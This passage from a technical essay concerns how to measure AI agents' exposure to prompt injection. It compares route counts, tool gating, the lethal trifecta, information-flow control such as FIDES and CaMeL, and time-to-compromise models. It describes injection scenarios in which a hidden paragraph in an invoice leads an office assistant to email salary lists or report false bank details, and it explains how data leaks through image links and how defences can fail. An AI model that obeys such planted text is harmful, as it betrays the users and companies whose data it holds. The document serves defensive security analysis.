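In a conventional program, programmers decide which inputs can affect which outputs. For example, a file server passes a login name to the function that checks it, and the name can't cause the server to delete a file unless there is a bug. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts this with agents, in which data can flow from any untrusted input to any output or tool call. *A Survey on Agentic Security* adds that the shared context doesn't record where each piece of text came from.

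Counting routes describes this structure better than the sum does, but it doesn't measure exposure either, because the routes all pass through one model and so aren't 20 separate chances for an attacker. Suppose a certain paragraph has a 10% chance of hijacking the assistant from any one of the four sources. If the four chances were independent, an attacker who used all four sources would succeed about 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). If the model reacts the same way wherever the paragraph appears, the attacker's chance stays at 10%. The actual chance is probably between these figures, and the number of routes doesn't help estimate it.

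The figure of 20 also leaves out longer routes. A web page might lead the assistant to save a note on Monday, and the note might lead it to send an email on Thursday.

Van hamme and colleagues avoid adding routes together. They divide an attack into objectives that must all succeed, such as manipulating the model and getting the data out. For each objective they list the possible methods and take the most likely one, since an attacker will choose the easiest. They then take the lowest of these values as the likelihood of the whole attack, because the attack fails if any objective does. In symbols,

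likelihood = min over objectives (max over methods).

Under this rule, adding a source that is no easier to exploit than the inbox changes nothing.

The booking website shows how this differs from a count. With the default settings, both objectives have a high likelihood. The impact of leaking customers' records is also high, so the risk is 9, the top of the scale. The developer could run the agent's commands in a sandbox with no network access, which would close one way of getting data out. A count of routes would fall, but the risk would stay at 9 because the agent could still send data by email or hide it in the address of an image that the developer's messaging app loads automatically. The risk falls to 3 only after the developer both restricts who can receive mail and removes web addresses from the agent's replies.

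Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may underestimate risk when several moderately likely paths interact, and they recommend also examining the full set of feasible attacks. The likelihoods are expert judgements on a three-step scale, so the risk scores are ordinal.

### Three changes to the assistant

The table shows what the sum and the number of routes do when the company changes the assistant.

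| Assistant | Sources plus tools | Routes | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with four sources and five tools | 9 | 20 | Baseline |
| Original with a different model | 9 | 20 | Could rise or fall |
| Original with a second inbox | 10 | 25 | Slightly higher, if at all |
| The same two inboxes merged into one | 9 | 20 | Same as with two inboxes |
| Original with a handbook only trusted staff can edit | 10 | 25 | Almost the same as the baseline |

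Replacing the model is the most damaging case for the metric. Models differ in how readily they follow planted instructions, so a replacement could make the assistant much easier or much harder to hijack without changing either number. The defence that the metric measures design and not code quality is weaker here, because the model chooses every action.

In the second case, the assistant reads the employee's own inbox and a shared one for invoices, using the same tool for both. The company then forwards all invoices to the employee's inbox and disconnects the shared one from the assistant. Outsiders can still write to both addresses, and the assistant still reads everything they send. But the sum falls by 1 and the number of routes by 5, so a developer can improve either score by rerouting mail.

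The effort term helps only with the handbook. Both counts treat the handbook like any other source, but an analyst using the file-server weights would give it an effort of 5 instead of 1, so it would add only a fifth as much as an open inbox. This is roughly right as long as the handbook contains only the staff's own words. If an editor pastes in a supplier's instructions, the supplier's text reaches the assistant even though the supplier has no right to edit the handbook. The weight should therefore depend on whose words a source can contain, which can be a much larger group than the people with permission to change it.

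The counts also don't reflect the difference between the assistant's two original versions, which is whether a person has to approve outgoing mail. Both versions have the same sources and tools, so each has counts of 9 and 20.

### Published inventories of agent attack surfaces

Several groups have published lists of the places where attackers can reach an agent. *A Survey on Agentic Security* lists eight entry points and counts the papers that describe attacks on each. Of the 74 papers it could classify, 42 (56.8%) describe attacks on the conversation, meaning the user's query or the standing instructions. Tool responses are attacked in 24 papers, the agent's observations of its environment in 20 and retrieved documents in 17. Only 5 describe attacks on messages between agents, and none describes an attack on the step in which an agent rereads its own reasoning.

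These figures measure researchers' attention. According to the survey, researchers focus on conversation partly because they can test it without building tools or a memory. Only one of the survey's 25 benchmark papers tests memory, so an analyst who derived weights for agents from these counts would make memory look nearly harmless.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun mark ten attack surfaces on a diagram of a typical agent. Their table has eight rows, which include prompts and other content, tools, cloud services, memory, communication between agents and the supply chain. For each row, it gives the attacker's goals, the conditions an attack needs and how long its effects last. Memory attacks, for instance, need writable memory, and their effects persist in it. This part of the work lists the surfaces without weighting them or combining them into a total.

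They do propose a separate measure, privilege-escalation distance. The analyst draws a graph in which each arrow shows that one part of the system can influence another, then finds the shortest path from any untrusted input to any privileged action. A longer distance means more barriers. In the version of the office assistant that sends mail without approval, the path from an incoming email to the model to an outgoing email has two steps. Adding human approval makes it three. But opening a web page can also leak data and needs no approval, so if the analyst counts that as a privileged action, the shortest distance is two in both versions. Each step has a length of 1 unless the analyst decides otherwise, so by default a careful human reviewer counts the same as a crude filter.

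Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, analyse the Agent Payments Protocol, Google's system for letting agents shop and pay on a user's behalf. The protocol relies on mandates, which are signed records of what the user has authorised. Signatures protect a mandate from later changes, but an attacker can still manipulate the product listings or messages that an agent reads before the mandate is signed. Aviv and colleagues identify eleven attack surfaces in three categories:

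- seven are participants and the software they run, such as the shopping agent, the merchant's agent and the registry where agents find each other;
- two are communication channels, one between agents and one between agents and their tools;
- two are kinds of data, namely signed records and outside knowledge such as product catalogues.

These categories closely resemble Manadhata and Wing's methods, channels and data, which suggests that the old definition is still a good guide to where to look. But Aviv and colleagues don't weight the eleven surfaces or add them up. They use AIVSS to score each of 48 specific threats in every type of deployment where it applies, and they rate eight threats as high in at least one type. The analysis therefore gives no overall measure of how exposed a deployment is.

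The count of eleven can't serve as an attack surface metric because it doesn't reflect how the tool channel is deployed. Aviv and colleagues list the channel as a single surface, but some deployments don't have one, and in others the shopping agent and the merchant's agent either share a tool server or each have their own. An attacker who takes over a shared server can influence both sides of a purchase, while one who takes over a separate server can directly influence only one side.

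## Measuring what a hijacked agent could reach

Both versions of the office assistant had the same counts of sources and routes, although only version B can send mail without approval. The versions differ in what the assistant may do once an attacker controls it. An analyst can study this separately by assuming that an injection has succeeded and asking what data the hijacked agent could obtain and what actions it could take, which together make up the agent's reach. Reach corresponds to damage potential in the damage potential-effort ratio, but it describes the whole agent instead of each entry point.

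### Risky tools in view

An agent that is only summarising an email doesn't need a tool for sending mail. If it can see one anyway, the user's protection depends on the model refusing any instruction hidden in the email. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) therefore measures which tools a model can see at each step. It labels a tool low risk if it only reads, medium risk if it makes changes that someone can undo, and high risk if its effects are irreversible, visible to outsiders or transfer value. Medium-risk and high-risk tools are called "risk-bearing", and each has a list of facts that must hold before the agent may use it, such as that someone has confirmed a message's recipient.

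If *V* is the set of tools visible at one step, their measures are:

- **Attack surface**, AS(*V*): the number of risk-bearing tools in *V*. (This is a much narrower use of the term than Manadhata and Wing's.)
- **Unauthorised exposure**, UE(*V*): the number of risk-bearing tools in *V* whose required facts don't yet hold.
- **Weighted attack surface**, WAS(*V*) = Σ risk(*t*) over all tools *t* in *V*, where a low-risk tool counts 0, a medium-risk tool 1 and a high-risk tool 4.

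To lower these numbers, they propose risk-aware causal gating. At each step, the software looks for chains of tools that lead to the user's goal and scores each one as its number of tools plus λ times its total risk. It picks the chain with the lowest score and shows the agent only the next tool in it. If that tool is risk-bearing and unauthorised, the software hides it and instead shows a tool that can establish the missing fact.

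Iyer and Babu tested this on 182 simulated tasks with about 100 tools for email, calendars and files. In 80 of the tasks, a risky tool looks useful before anyone has authorised it. They attacked each of these 80 tasks with three differently worded injections, for a total of 240 attacks. A simple program replaced the model and followed every injection whose target tool was visible to it.

| Tools the agent sees | Risk-bearing tools per step | Weighted total per step | Unauthorised exposures per task | Attacks that succeed |
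|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 26.00 | 95.00 | 76.16 | 100% |
| Ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 7.77 | 5.51 | 100% |
| Any that could run now | 1.51 | 4.74 | 3.11 | 75% |
| Next one needed, ignoring risk | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 25% |
| Risk-aware gating, λ = 2 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0% |

The number of risk-bearing tools poorly predicts how many attacks succeed. Choosing tools by keyword cut that number by about 90%, but every attack still worked because an attacker needs only one suitable tool. The methods in the last two rows differ by just 0.02 tools per step, yet one let through a quarter of the attacks and the other let through none. Unauthorised exposure is more informative, since only the method that reduced it to zero stopped every attack.

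A method could also reach zero by hiding every tool, so Iyer and Babu added two checks against over-blocking. Gold-tool exposure is the share of steps at which the agent can see the next tool in the reference solution, and gating scored 0.94. The over-block rate is the share of tasks requiring authorisation that fail because a necessary tool never appeared. With gating, this rate was 0 and the agent completed every task. But these results depend on λ. At 0.5, the penalty for risk was too small, so the software chose short routes through tools that it then hid from the agent. The over-block rate rose to 50% and task completion fell to 89%.

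They repeated the 240 attacks with seven language models, including Claude Opus 4 and Amazon's Nova Premier. Under gating, none of the models made the call the attacker wanted. When the software showed the next tool needed and ignored risk, every model made that call in exactly 25% of trials. Such uniform results from models of very different sizes suggest that the 25% reflects the benchmark more than the models. A dangerous shortcut exists in 20 of the 80 tasks, or 25%, and the test software forced the models to pick a tool where it could.

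Iyer and Babu wrote the tasks, risk labels and injections themselves, and they say the method still needs testing on independent benchmarks. The method also fails if an attacker can fake an authorisation. When Iyer and Babu let injected text set the fact that unlocks a tool, 25% of attacks succeeded again.

The weight of 4 is also a judgement. They chose it so that one high-risk tool would count for more than two medium-risk ones, although 3 would also achieve this, and they argue that the exact value is unimportant. This is true of the gating method, where changing λ can compensate for a different weight, but not of the weighted total as a measure. With a weight of 4, one high-risk tool scores higher than three medium-risk tools (4 against 3), but with a weight of 2 it scores lower (2 against 3). The risk labels only rank the tools, so both weights are consistent with them, and the total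 fails the renumbering test.

Labelling the office assistant's five tools also takes some judgement. Reading the inbox and searching files are low risk, saving a note is medium and sending mail is high. The tool that opens web pages only reads, but it can also leak data. Iyer and Babu advise taking the higher label when in doubt, so version B has three risk-bearing tools and a weighted total of 9. Version A gets the same scores if the assessor treats its mail tool as one that sends. If the assessor treats it as one that writes drafts, which Iyer and Babu class as medium risk, version A's total falls to 6.

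### Distance and cost

Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose two other measures that bear on reach. One is the privilege-escalation distance described in the previous section, which in symbols is

PED = min dist(*u*, π) over all untrusted inputs *u* and privileged actions π.

The distance measures the barriers between the inbox and a tool, but not how much damage the tool could do. A tool that empties a bank account can be as far from the inbox as one that renames a file.

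Cost-exploit susceptibility is the money an attacker can be expected to make the agent waste over *T* steps:

CES = E[ Σ *c*(*a*ₜ) ], summing over *t* = 1 to *T*.

Here *a*ₜ is the action at step *t*, and *c* is its price in computing, storage, data transfer and calls to paid services. The expectation is for a particular attack strategy, so it already includes the chance that the agent obeys. To isolate reach, an analyst would have to assume the agent always obeys.

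Suppose a hijacked assistant keeps opening web pages, taking one step every ten seconds at 3 cents a step. It wastes $10.80 an hour. A limit of 50 steps per task would cap the loss at $1.50 per task. But emailing the salary lists to an outsider takes only a few steps and costs a few cents, so the worst thing the assistant could do barely adds to the total when exposure is measured in money wasted. The measure is still useful for setting spending limits, and amounts of money can be meaningfully added and compared as ratios.

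Dehghantanha and Homayoun explain how to compute both measures, but their test system is conceptual and they report no values for any real agent. It is therefore unknown how well either measure matches the harm attackers do.

### Dangerous combinations

A different approach is to look for abilities that are dangerous together. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) names three: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, fetch private data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents this theft.

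The combination is easy to create by accident. Willison describes a GitHub connector that had all three abilities by itself: it could read public bug reports, open private code and publish changes. The ways an agent can send data out are especially hard to list, because loading an image or showing the user a link to click can be enough.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties:

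- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta's example is an email assistant much like version B. A spam message contains instructions to forward the inbox's private contents to an attacker. The developer can prevent the attack by accepting mail only from trusted senders, by running the assistant where it has no private data, or by having a person check each draft. An agent's configuration can also change partway through a session. For instance, it might browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

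Willison, in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), welcomed the rule because it includes harms from changing state, while his trifecta covers only data theft. In a later addition to the piece, he objected that the rule treats untrusted input combined with the ability to change state as safe, even though that pair can cause harm without any private data. For example, an agent that reads public comments and edits a public website could deface the site.

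Version B of the office assistant has the trifecta and breaks the Rule of Two. So does version A, because it can open web pages without approval. The table compares both with a third design, a more restricted version A that can open only exact addresses on an approved list and whose replies contain no links or images. In the table, version A's mail tool writes drafts, and only actions that send data out count as privileged.

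| Measure | Version B | Version A | Version A, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-bearing tools in view | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Weighted total | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Privilege-escalation distance | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Lethal trifecta | Present | Present | Absent if approval works |
| Rule of Two | Broken | Broken | Met, unless saving a note counts as changing state |

The last cell matters because a saved note can carry an attacker's instruction into a later session, even though saving the note changes nothing outside the assistant.

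Both combination rules are coarse measures. Giving version B access to the company's bank account would greatly increase its reach without changing either result. Their advantage is that they point to a specific repair. The table shows that approving mail achieves little while the web remains open, which a reader could miss by looking only at the fall from 9 to 6.

### Tracking where data came from

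Combination rules treat the agent as a whole, so one untrusted email makes everything it does suspect. Information-flow control is more precise because it labels each piece of data and checks the labels before every action. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) concludes that an action can be unsafe because of what influenced it, even if its content looks harmless.

FIDES, a system from Microsoft that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe, uses two labels. One records whether data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any ingredient is, and only people allowed to read every ingredient may read it:

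readers(*x* combined with *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*).

Ordinary code, not the model, then applies two rules. The trusted-action rule allows a consequential action only if no untrusted text influenced the decision to take it. The permitted-flow rule allows data to go only to people who are allowed to read it. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues explain in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) that a tool for sending data out needs to satisfy only one of the two.

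Suppose version B had these checks when it opened the invoice with the hidden paragraph. The invoice is untrusted, so once the model reads it, the context becomes untrusted too. If the model then tries to email the salary lists to the outsider, the trusted-action rule forbids it because the context is untrusted, and the permitted-flow rule forbids it because the outsider isn't allowed to read the lists. The code blocks the message however persuasive the hidden paragraph was.

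Blocking everything after the first untrusted email would make the assistant nearly useless, so FIDES can instead keep untrusted text away from the model that plans. The planner receives only a variable that stands for the text, which it can pass to other tools. To summarise the morning's mail for a manager, the planner passes the variable to a second model that has no tools, receives the summary as another variable and sends that to the manager. The hidden paragraph might distort the summary, but it can't add a recipient.

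In CaMeL, a related system from Google DeepMind, the model writes a program, and the software that runs it tracks where every value came from. Willison welcomed CaMeL as a break from two and a half years of very little progress on prompt injection. According to Kolluri and colleagues, CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the tools return, whereas FIDES lets the planner look inside a variable but then restricts what it may do.

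The rules set a worst-case bound on what a hijacked agent can reach. An analyst can list the actions they allow and know that the agent can take no others, whatever the model writes. An attack success rate is an estimate, which a better attack can show to be too low. The bound holds only if the labels are right, the rules cover every way out of the system, and the tools and their descriptions are trustworthy. It therefore doesn't cover an attacker who writes a tool's description.

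Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted injections. They counted 152 successful injections against an undefended agent, 21 against FIDES with its rules switched off, and none against FIDES with its rules on.

### The cost in completed tasks

The table gives the percentage of AgentDojo tasks that agents using OpenAI's GPT-4o completed when nobody attacked them. The last column shows how many tasks are data-dependent, meaning the agent must read something before it can choose its steps.

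| Type of task | No defence | Labels and rules only | FIDES | Data-dependent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 | 5.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 | 10.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 43.8 |
| Messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 | 42.9 |

Part of this loss comes from the model's difficulty working with variables, and a better model reduces it. Replacing GPT-4o with OpenAI's o1 raised FIDES's travel score from 41% to 68%. The rest of the loss is deliberate. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Injections exploit this same behavior, so the rules block these tasks for any model.

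Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair to the defences. A defended agent must finish without human help, while the undefended agent takes actions that many real products would ask a person to approve. They therefore measure the share of tasks an agent completes with at most *k* approvals. With OpenAI's o3-mini and no approvals, an ordinary agent that must ask before every consequential action completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks, and FIDES completed 50.1%. Their system, Prudentia, completed 59.1%. It tells the planner about the rules so that the planner can take them into account.

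Researchers proposing alternatives to CaMeL report larger losses in task completion. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, ran CaMeL on 15 open models, most of them small. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed just 24.9% of tasks without an attack, compared with 59.4% for undefended agents. It also used more than three times as much text per task. One reason is that small models often write programs that don't run. *DefenseComposer* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 30.0% of tasks and used nearly five times the usual amount of text. In *ActGuard* (2026), CaMeL stopped every attack on a benchmark called AgentDyn but completed none of the tasks under attack, while an undefended agent completed 35.36%. A bound on an agent's reach means little without its completion rate, because an agent that completes no tasks also has a very small reach.

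Before the agent reads any outside text, Xu and colleagues' own system, CapLite, fixes the list of changes the agent will make. It also requires every recipient, amount and destination to appear in the user's request, and it doesn't rely on the model to write a program or a security policy. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded. When there was no attack, CapLite completed 28.1% of tasks, slightly more than CaMeL, and used less than a fifth as much text.

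Li and colleagues report a much smaller loss for PACE, which checks the origin and authority of each tool call just before it runs. Across eight benchmarks, its task completion rate was at most three percentage points below an undefended agent's. But they measured this loss and the attack rates on a version that can restore calls one of its checks has blocked. The full worst-case bound applies only to a stricter version, which they didn't test.

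### How tools are split

Developers can change the number of tools without changing what the agent can do. If the company replaced version B's five tools with a single command line that could do the same things, the number of risk-bearing tools would fall from 3 to 1 and the weighted total from 9 to 4. A hijacked agent could still reach at least as much, and probably more, because a command line can do many other things.

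Iyer and Babu avoid this problem in their experiment by giving every method the same tools. Their numbers are reasonable for comparing ways of filtering one toolset, but not for comparing agents from different developers. Effects are a sounder unit of measurement. PACE, for example, breaks each call into the operation, the resource it affects and whether the change persists. "Send payroll files to outside addresses" is the same entry whether the agent does it with one tool or three. Splitting tools also doesn't affect the trifecta or the Rule of Two, since they depend only on what the whole agent can do.

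### Approval without attention

Meta acknowledges that a design can satisfy its rule and still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning. Kolluri and colleagues describe confirmation fatigue, in which people who see too many requests stop reading them. An attacker may also be able to influence the text of a request.

Human approval is difficult to account for in worst-case measures. If the analyst assumes the worst about the person as well as the model, the person approves every draft, and versions A and B of the assistant have the same reach. Approval lowers the chance of harm, but estimating by how much requires observing real people as they review real drafts. None of the measures in this section includes such an estimate. Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would stop any malicious action.

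Data tracking can make approval more reliable by reserving it for doubtful cases. With o3-mini, the ordinary agent needed about 48 approvals across the AgentDojo tasks it completed, while FIDES needed about 19. Prudentia can also ask a person to vouch for a document once, so a trustworthy email containing ten jobs requires one decision instead of ten. However, a mistake in that decision would let the email direct all the later steps.

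### Harm through permitted actions

A hijacked agent can do damage without exceeding its permissions. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to summarise the invoice for the accounts department, and the hidden paragraph makes the assistant report a different bank account. The company then pays a thief, even though the employee chose the recipient, the recipient is allowed to read the invoice, and every step follows the rules.

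Benchmark results contain milder cases of this. With FIDES's rules on, AgentDojo's automatic scoring still recorded three successful attacks, which Costa and colleagues removed after inspecting them by hand. They did the same for the other planners they tested. Some of the removed cases were attempts that the rules had blocked. Others were actions the rules allow, such as sending a message without a link, or attacks that changed only the wording of a text. The resulting count of zero therefore means that no attack broke the rules, which is a weaker claim than that no attacker got anything.

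Other defences leave similar gaps. Iyer and Babu's gating doesn't prevent misuse of a tool that the user has properly authorised, and CapLite controls who receives a message but not its contents. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without determining which actions it is authorised to take there.

An inventory of reach should therefore include what an attacker could do by changing the content of each permitted action. For the office assistant, it would list sending false payment details to the accounts department as well as sending salary lists to strangers. Narrower permissions can shorten the list, but an assistant that can summarise an invoice can also misreport it.

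## Time to compromise and the number of attempts an attacker needs

Measures of reach assume that a hijack has already succeeded. Exposure also depends on how hard the agent is to hijack. For conventional systems, engineers have often expressed this difficulty as a time. Time to compromise is the estimated time an attacker of a given skill needs to break into a system. Safe makers similarly rate a safe by how many minutes it resists a burglar's tools.

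### Effort before time

The idea comes from reliability engineering, which describes a machine by its mean time to failure. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, asked whether security could have a similar measure, based on how a system behaves under attack and not on which safeguards its designers put in. They doubted that time was the right variable, because a system that nobody attacks can run forever without a breach. They proposed effort, which covers money and the attacker's experience as well as hours, and includes practice on other systems. If *E* is the effort that goes into the next breach, the security function is

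*R*(*e*) = P(*E* > *e*),

the probability that the system holds out against effort *e*.

Littlewood and colleagues regarded how breaches depend on effort as a property of the system, and how much effort attackers spend in a year as a property of its surroundings. The florist and the arms manufacturer with identical assistants would have the same *R*, but attackers would spend more effort on the arms manufacturer.

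The simplest model gives every attempt the same chance of success, whatever happened before. The number of attempts until a breach then has a geometric distribution. When the chance is small, this is close to the exponential distribution that engineers use for random failures. Both distributions are memoryless, so an attacker who has failed for a week can expect to need as many further attempts as when she started.

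Real attackers get closer to success through failed attempts. Someone who guesses among *n* passwords without repeating herself has a 1/*n* chance on the first guess and a 1/(*n* − *m*) chance on the next guess after *m* failures. Littlewood and colleagues note that she could also sell her list of failures to another attacker. Attackers also abandon methods that have stopped working and invent ones that nobody had imagined. After a first breach, the same flaw may allow many more with little extra effort.

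### What the data support

*Towards operational measures of computer security* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1995) described two experiments on measuring an attacker's effort and reward. *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) used data from intrusion experiments to divide an attack into three phases, in which attackers first learn about the system, then try standard attacks, and finally have to innovate. Jonsson and Olovsson expected few successes in the first and last phases. In the standard phase, the times between breaches fitted an exponential distribution, which suggests that reliability methods could work there.

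*A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (Holm, 2014) analysed the intrusions detected on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years. A log-normal distribution fitted the times between intrusions significantly better than an exponential one, and a Pareto distribution was the better fit for the time to the first intrusion. Both have heavy tails, so very long waits are much more common than under an exponential distribution. Later intrusions on the same computer also tended to come faster.

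The two findings are compatible. Suppose each computer has its own constant break-in rate λ, so that its wait is exponential, but the rates differ between computers. The share still intact at time *t* is the average of e^(−λ*t*). If the rates follow a gamma distribution with shape α and rate β, that average is

(1 + *t*/β)^(−α),

which is a form of the Pareto distribution. The easy computers fall early, and those that remain are increasingly the hard ones. Differences in how often attackers try would have the same effect as differences in defences, so a heavy tail in intrusion records doesn't reveal which of the two is responsible.

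### McQueen's model in days

McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005), in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, produced the best-known formula, for the control systems that run industrial equipment. It estimates how long an attacker needs to gain a given level of privilege on one component, and it combines three processes:

1. The component has known flaws, and the attacker already has a working exploit for one of them.
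2. The component has known flaws, but the attacker must find or write an exploit.
3. The attacker waits for a new flaw or discovers one.

Let *V* be the number of known flaws on the component, *m* the number of exploits the attacker has ready, and *k* the number of known flaws in a public database, which was 9,447 at the time. The probability that the attacker is in process 1 is

*P*₁ = 1 − e^(−*Vm*/*k*).

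Let *f* be the share of flaws that an attacker of this skill can exploit. The probability that none of the component's flaws is usable is *u* = (1 − *f*)^*V*, and the expected time to compromise is

*T* = *t*₁*P*₁ + *t*₂(1 − *P*₁)(1 − *u*) + *t*₃*u*(1 − *P*₁).

Here *t*₁ is 1 day, *t*₂ is 5.8 days multiplied by the expected number of flaws the attacker must try, and *t*₃ is (1/*f* − 0.5) × 30.42 + 5.8 days. The 5.8 days is the average time between a flaw's announcement and the release of exploit code, and 30.42 days is the average gap between new flaws.

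The table lists the inputs for each skill level and the published times, in days, for the weakest component of a test system. That component had 19 known flaws at first and 11 after improvements.

| Attacker | Ready exploits (*m*) | Usable share (*f*) | 19 known flaws | 11 known flaws | No known flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 50 | 0.15 | 55.5 | 79.1 | 193.4 |
| Beginner | 150 | 0.30 | 13.2 | 15.2 | 92.0 |
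| Intermediate | 250 | 0.55 | 6.5 | 7.6 | 45.9 |
| Expert | 450 | 1.00 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 21.0 |

For an expert facing 19 flaws, *P*₁ is 1 − e^(−19 × 450/9,447), or about 0.60. An expert can use every flaw, so *u* is 0 and the first one tried works. The expected time is 1 × 0.60 + 5.8 × 0.40, or about 2.9 days.

The improvements removed 86% of the flaws across the system but only 42% of those on this component, and they delayed an expert by less than a day. (McQueen and colleagues report that the time to compromise rose by 13% to 30%, although their published times for a novice rise by 43%.) Counting flaws alone would have greatly overstated the effect of the improvements.

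Only one of the model's three time distributions is supported by data. For the discovery of new flaws, McQueen and colleagues chose an exponential distribution, partly because earlier research on operating systems could not reject a constant rate of discovery. They chose a beta distribution for process 1 and a gamma distribution for process 2 because the curves had plausible shapes, and they state that they validated neither. The formula uses only the means, so the shapes don't affect *T*, but some of the means are weakly supported too. They set *t*₁ to one working day as a compromise between a consultant's remark that preparing an attack takes "a few days" and an experiment in which pairs of amateurs needed about four hours. The values of *f* come from one expert's judgement of 20 flaws.

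Leversage and Byres (2008) extended the approach in *Estimating a System's Mean Time-to-Compromise*. They divide a network into zones and describe how an attacker moves between them using a model of predators' behaviour from biology. Their attack paths are Markov chains, in which the next step depends only on the attacker's current state, and an algorithm assigns a time to each state. Zieger and colleagues (2018) revised McQueen's formula in *The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation* to correct mathematical and methodological shortcomings. For a novice facing a single known flaw, the original formula puts the expected number of flaws tried at 0.15, although success takes at least one try. Engineers still use the idea, and Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt updated it for industrial control systems in *Estimating the Time-To-Compromise of Exploiting Industrial Control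 System Vulnerabilities*.

### The office assistant as a target

The main input to McQueen's formula is the number of known flaws, *V*, but the office assistant's flaws can't be readily counted. An analyst who finds no catalogued flaw sets *V* to 0, and the formula gives 21 days for an expert and 193 for a novice. Treating prompt injection as one known flaw reduces the expert's time to 5.6 days. If the analyst counts every wording that might work, *V* becomes very large and the time approaches one day for every attacker. Independent assessors could therefore reach very different results for the same assistant, and none of these figures is very relevant to an attack that consists of sending an invoice.

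Skill is also hard to carry over. In McQueen's model, a better attacker has more exploits and can adapt more difficult code. The invoice's hidden paragraph is in plain English, so a novice can copy text that worked elsewhere or ask a language model to write fifty versions. Skill still helps. An adaptive attacker, who changes the attack in response to the defence and earlier failures, will do better than someone pasting old text, but neither *m* nor *f* measures that ability.

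Zones work poorly for a similar reason. An intruder in a factory network may have to move from the office computers to the control room and then to the machines. The assistant already has permission to read mail, search files and open web pages, so one successful message gives the attacker all of that access at once.

For most of the time to compromise, the attacker is waiting for the employee to ask for a summary. If the employee takes a two-week holiday, the time to compromise rises by two weeks, even though the assistant is no harder to hijack.

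### When the attacker is also a machine

McQueen's times are for human attackers working eight-hour days. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test that shows how much the choice of attacker matters. In the test, models attacked a conventional network, so the result doesn't directly measure how easily an injected email can mislead an agent.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the Zero Energy network has stronger security controls than an earlier one and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the figures for the three OpenAI models.

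| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the conditions that helped the model: AISI had switched off its cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave it a head start. The times therefore understate how long the public version would need to compromise a well-defended company.

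Even so, these results undermine any time-to-compromise estimate that engineers calibrated on human attackers. Nobody weakened Zero Energy between the runs of GPT-5.6 Sol and those of GPT-6.2 Astra, yet its time to compromise went from unknown to 15.4 hours. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish AISI's easier network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, AISI reported. Scaling the old estimates by a fixed factor wouldn't correct them, because the speed-up depends on the task. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to complete an exercise in analysing a compiled program, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 12 hours, roughly 70 times as long.

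Time is also no longer the main constraint, because an attacker can shorten it by paying to run more copies of a model at once. Someone who ran twelve copies of GPT-6.2 Astra in parallel might spend about $2,000, based on the median cost, and could expect the first success in close to the fastest time rather than the median time. A time to compromise therefore means little unless it is reported with a budget.

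Prices also vary widely between models. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* gives AISI's costs for a network test of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. It cost about $85 with two Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These prices don't account for differences in the chance of success, but a cheap, weaker model can make many more attempts for the same money. Reports of time or cost to compromise should name the attacking model and the date, because the figure depends on the model and can become obsolete within months.

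### Replacing time with attempts

For an agent, the natural unit of effort is the attempt. One attempt on the office assistant might be one message that enters its context and asks for the salary lists. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that all of *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If *p* = 0.02, a single attempt fails 98% of the time, but the probability that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. An attacker needs 35 attempts for a better than even chance of success and 149 for a chance above 95%. An analyst who knows how many attempts the attacker can make per day can convert these counts into time. At *r* attempts a day, the expected time to the first success is 1/(*rp*) days, which is 5 days for an attacker who sends ten messages a day.

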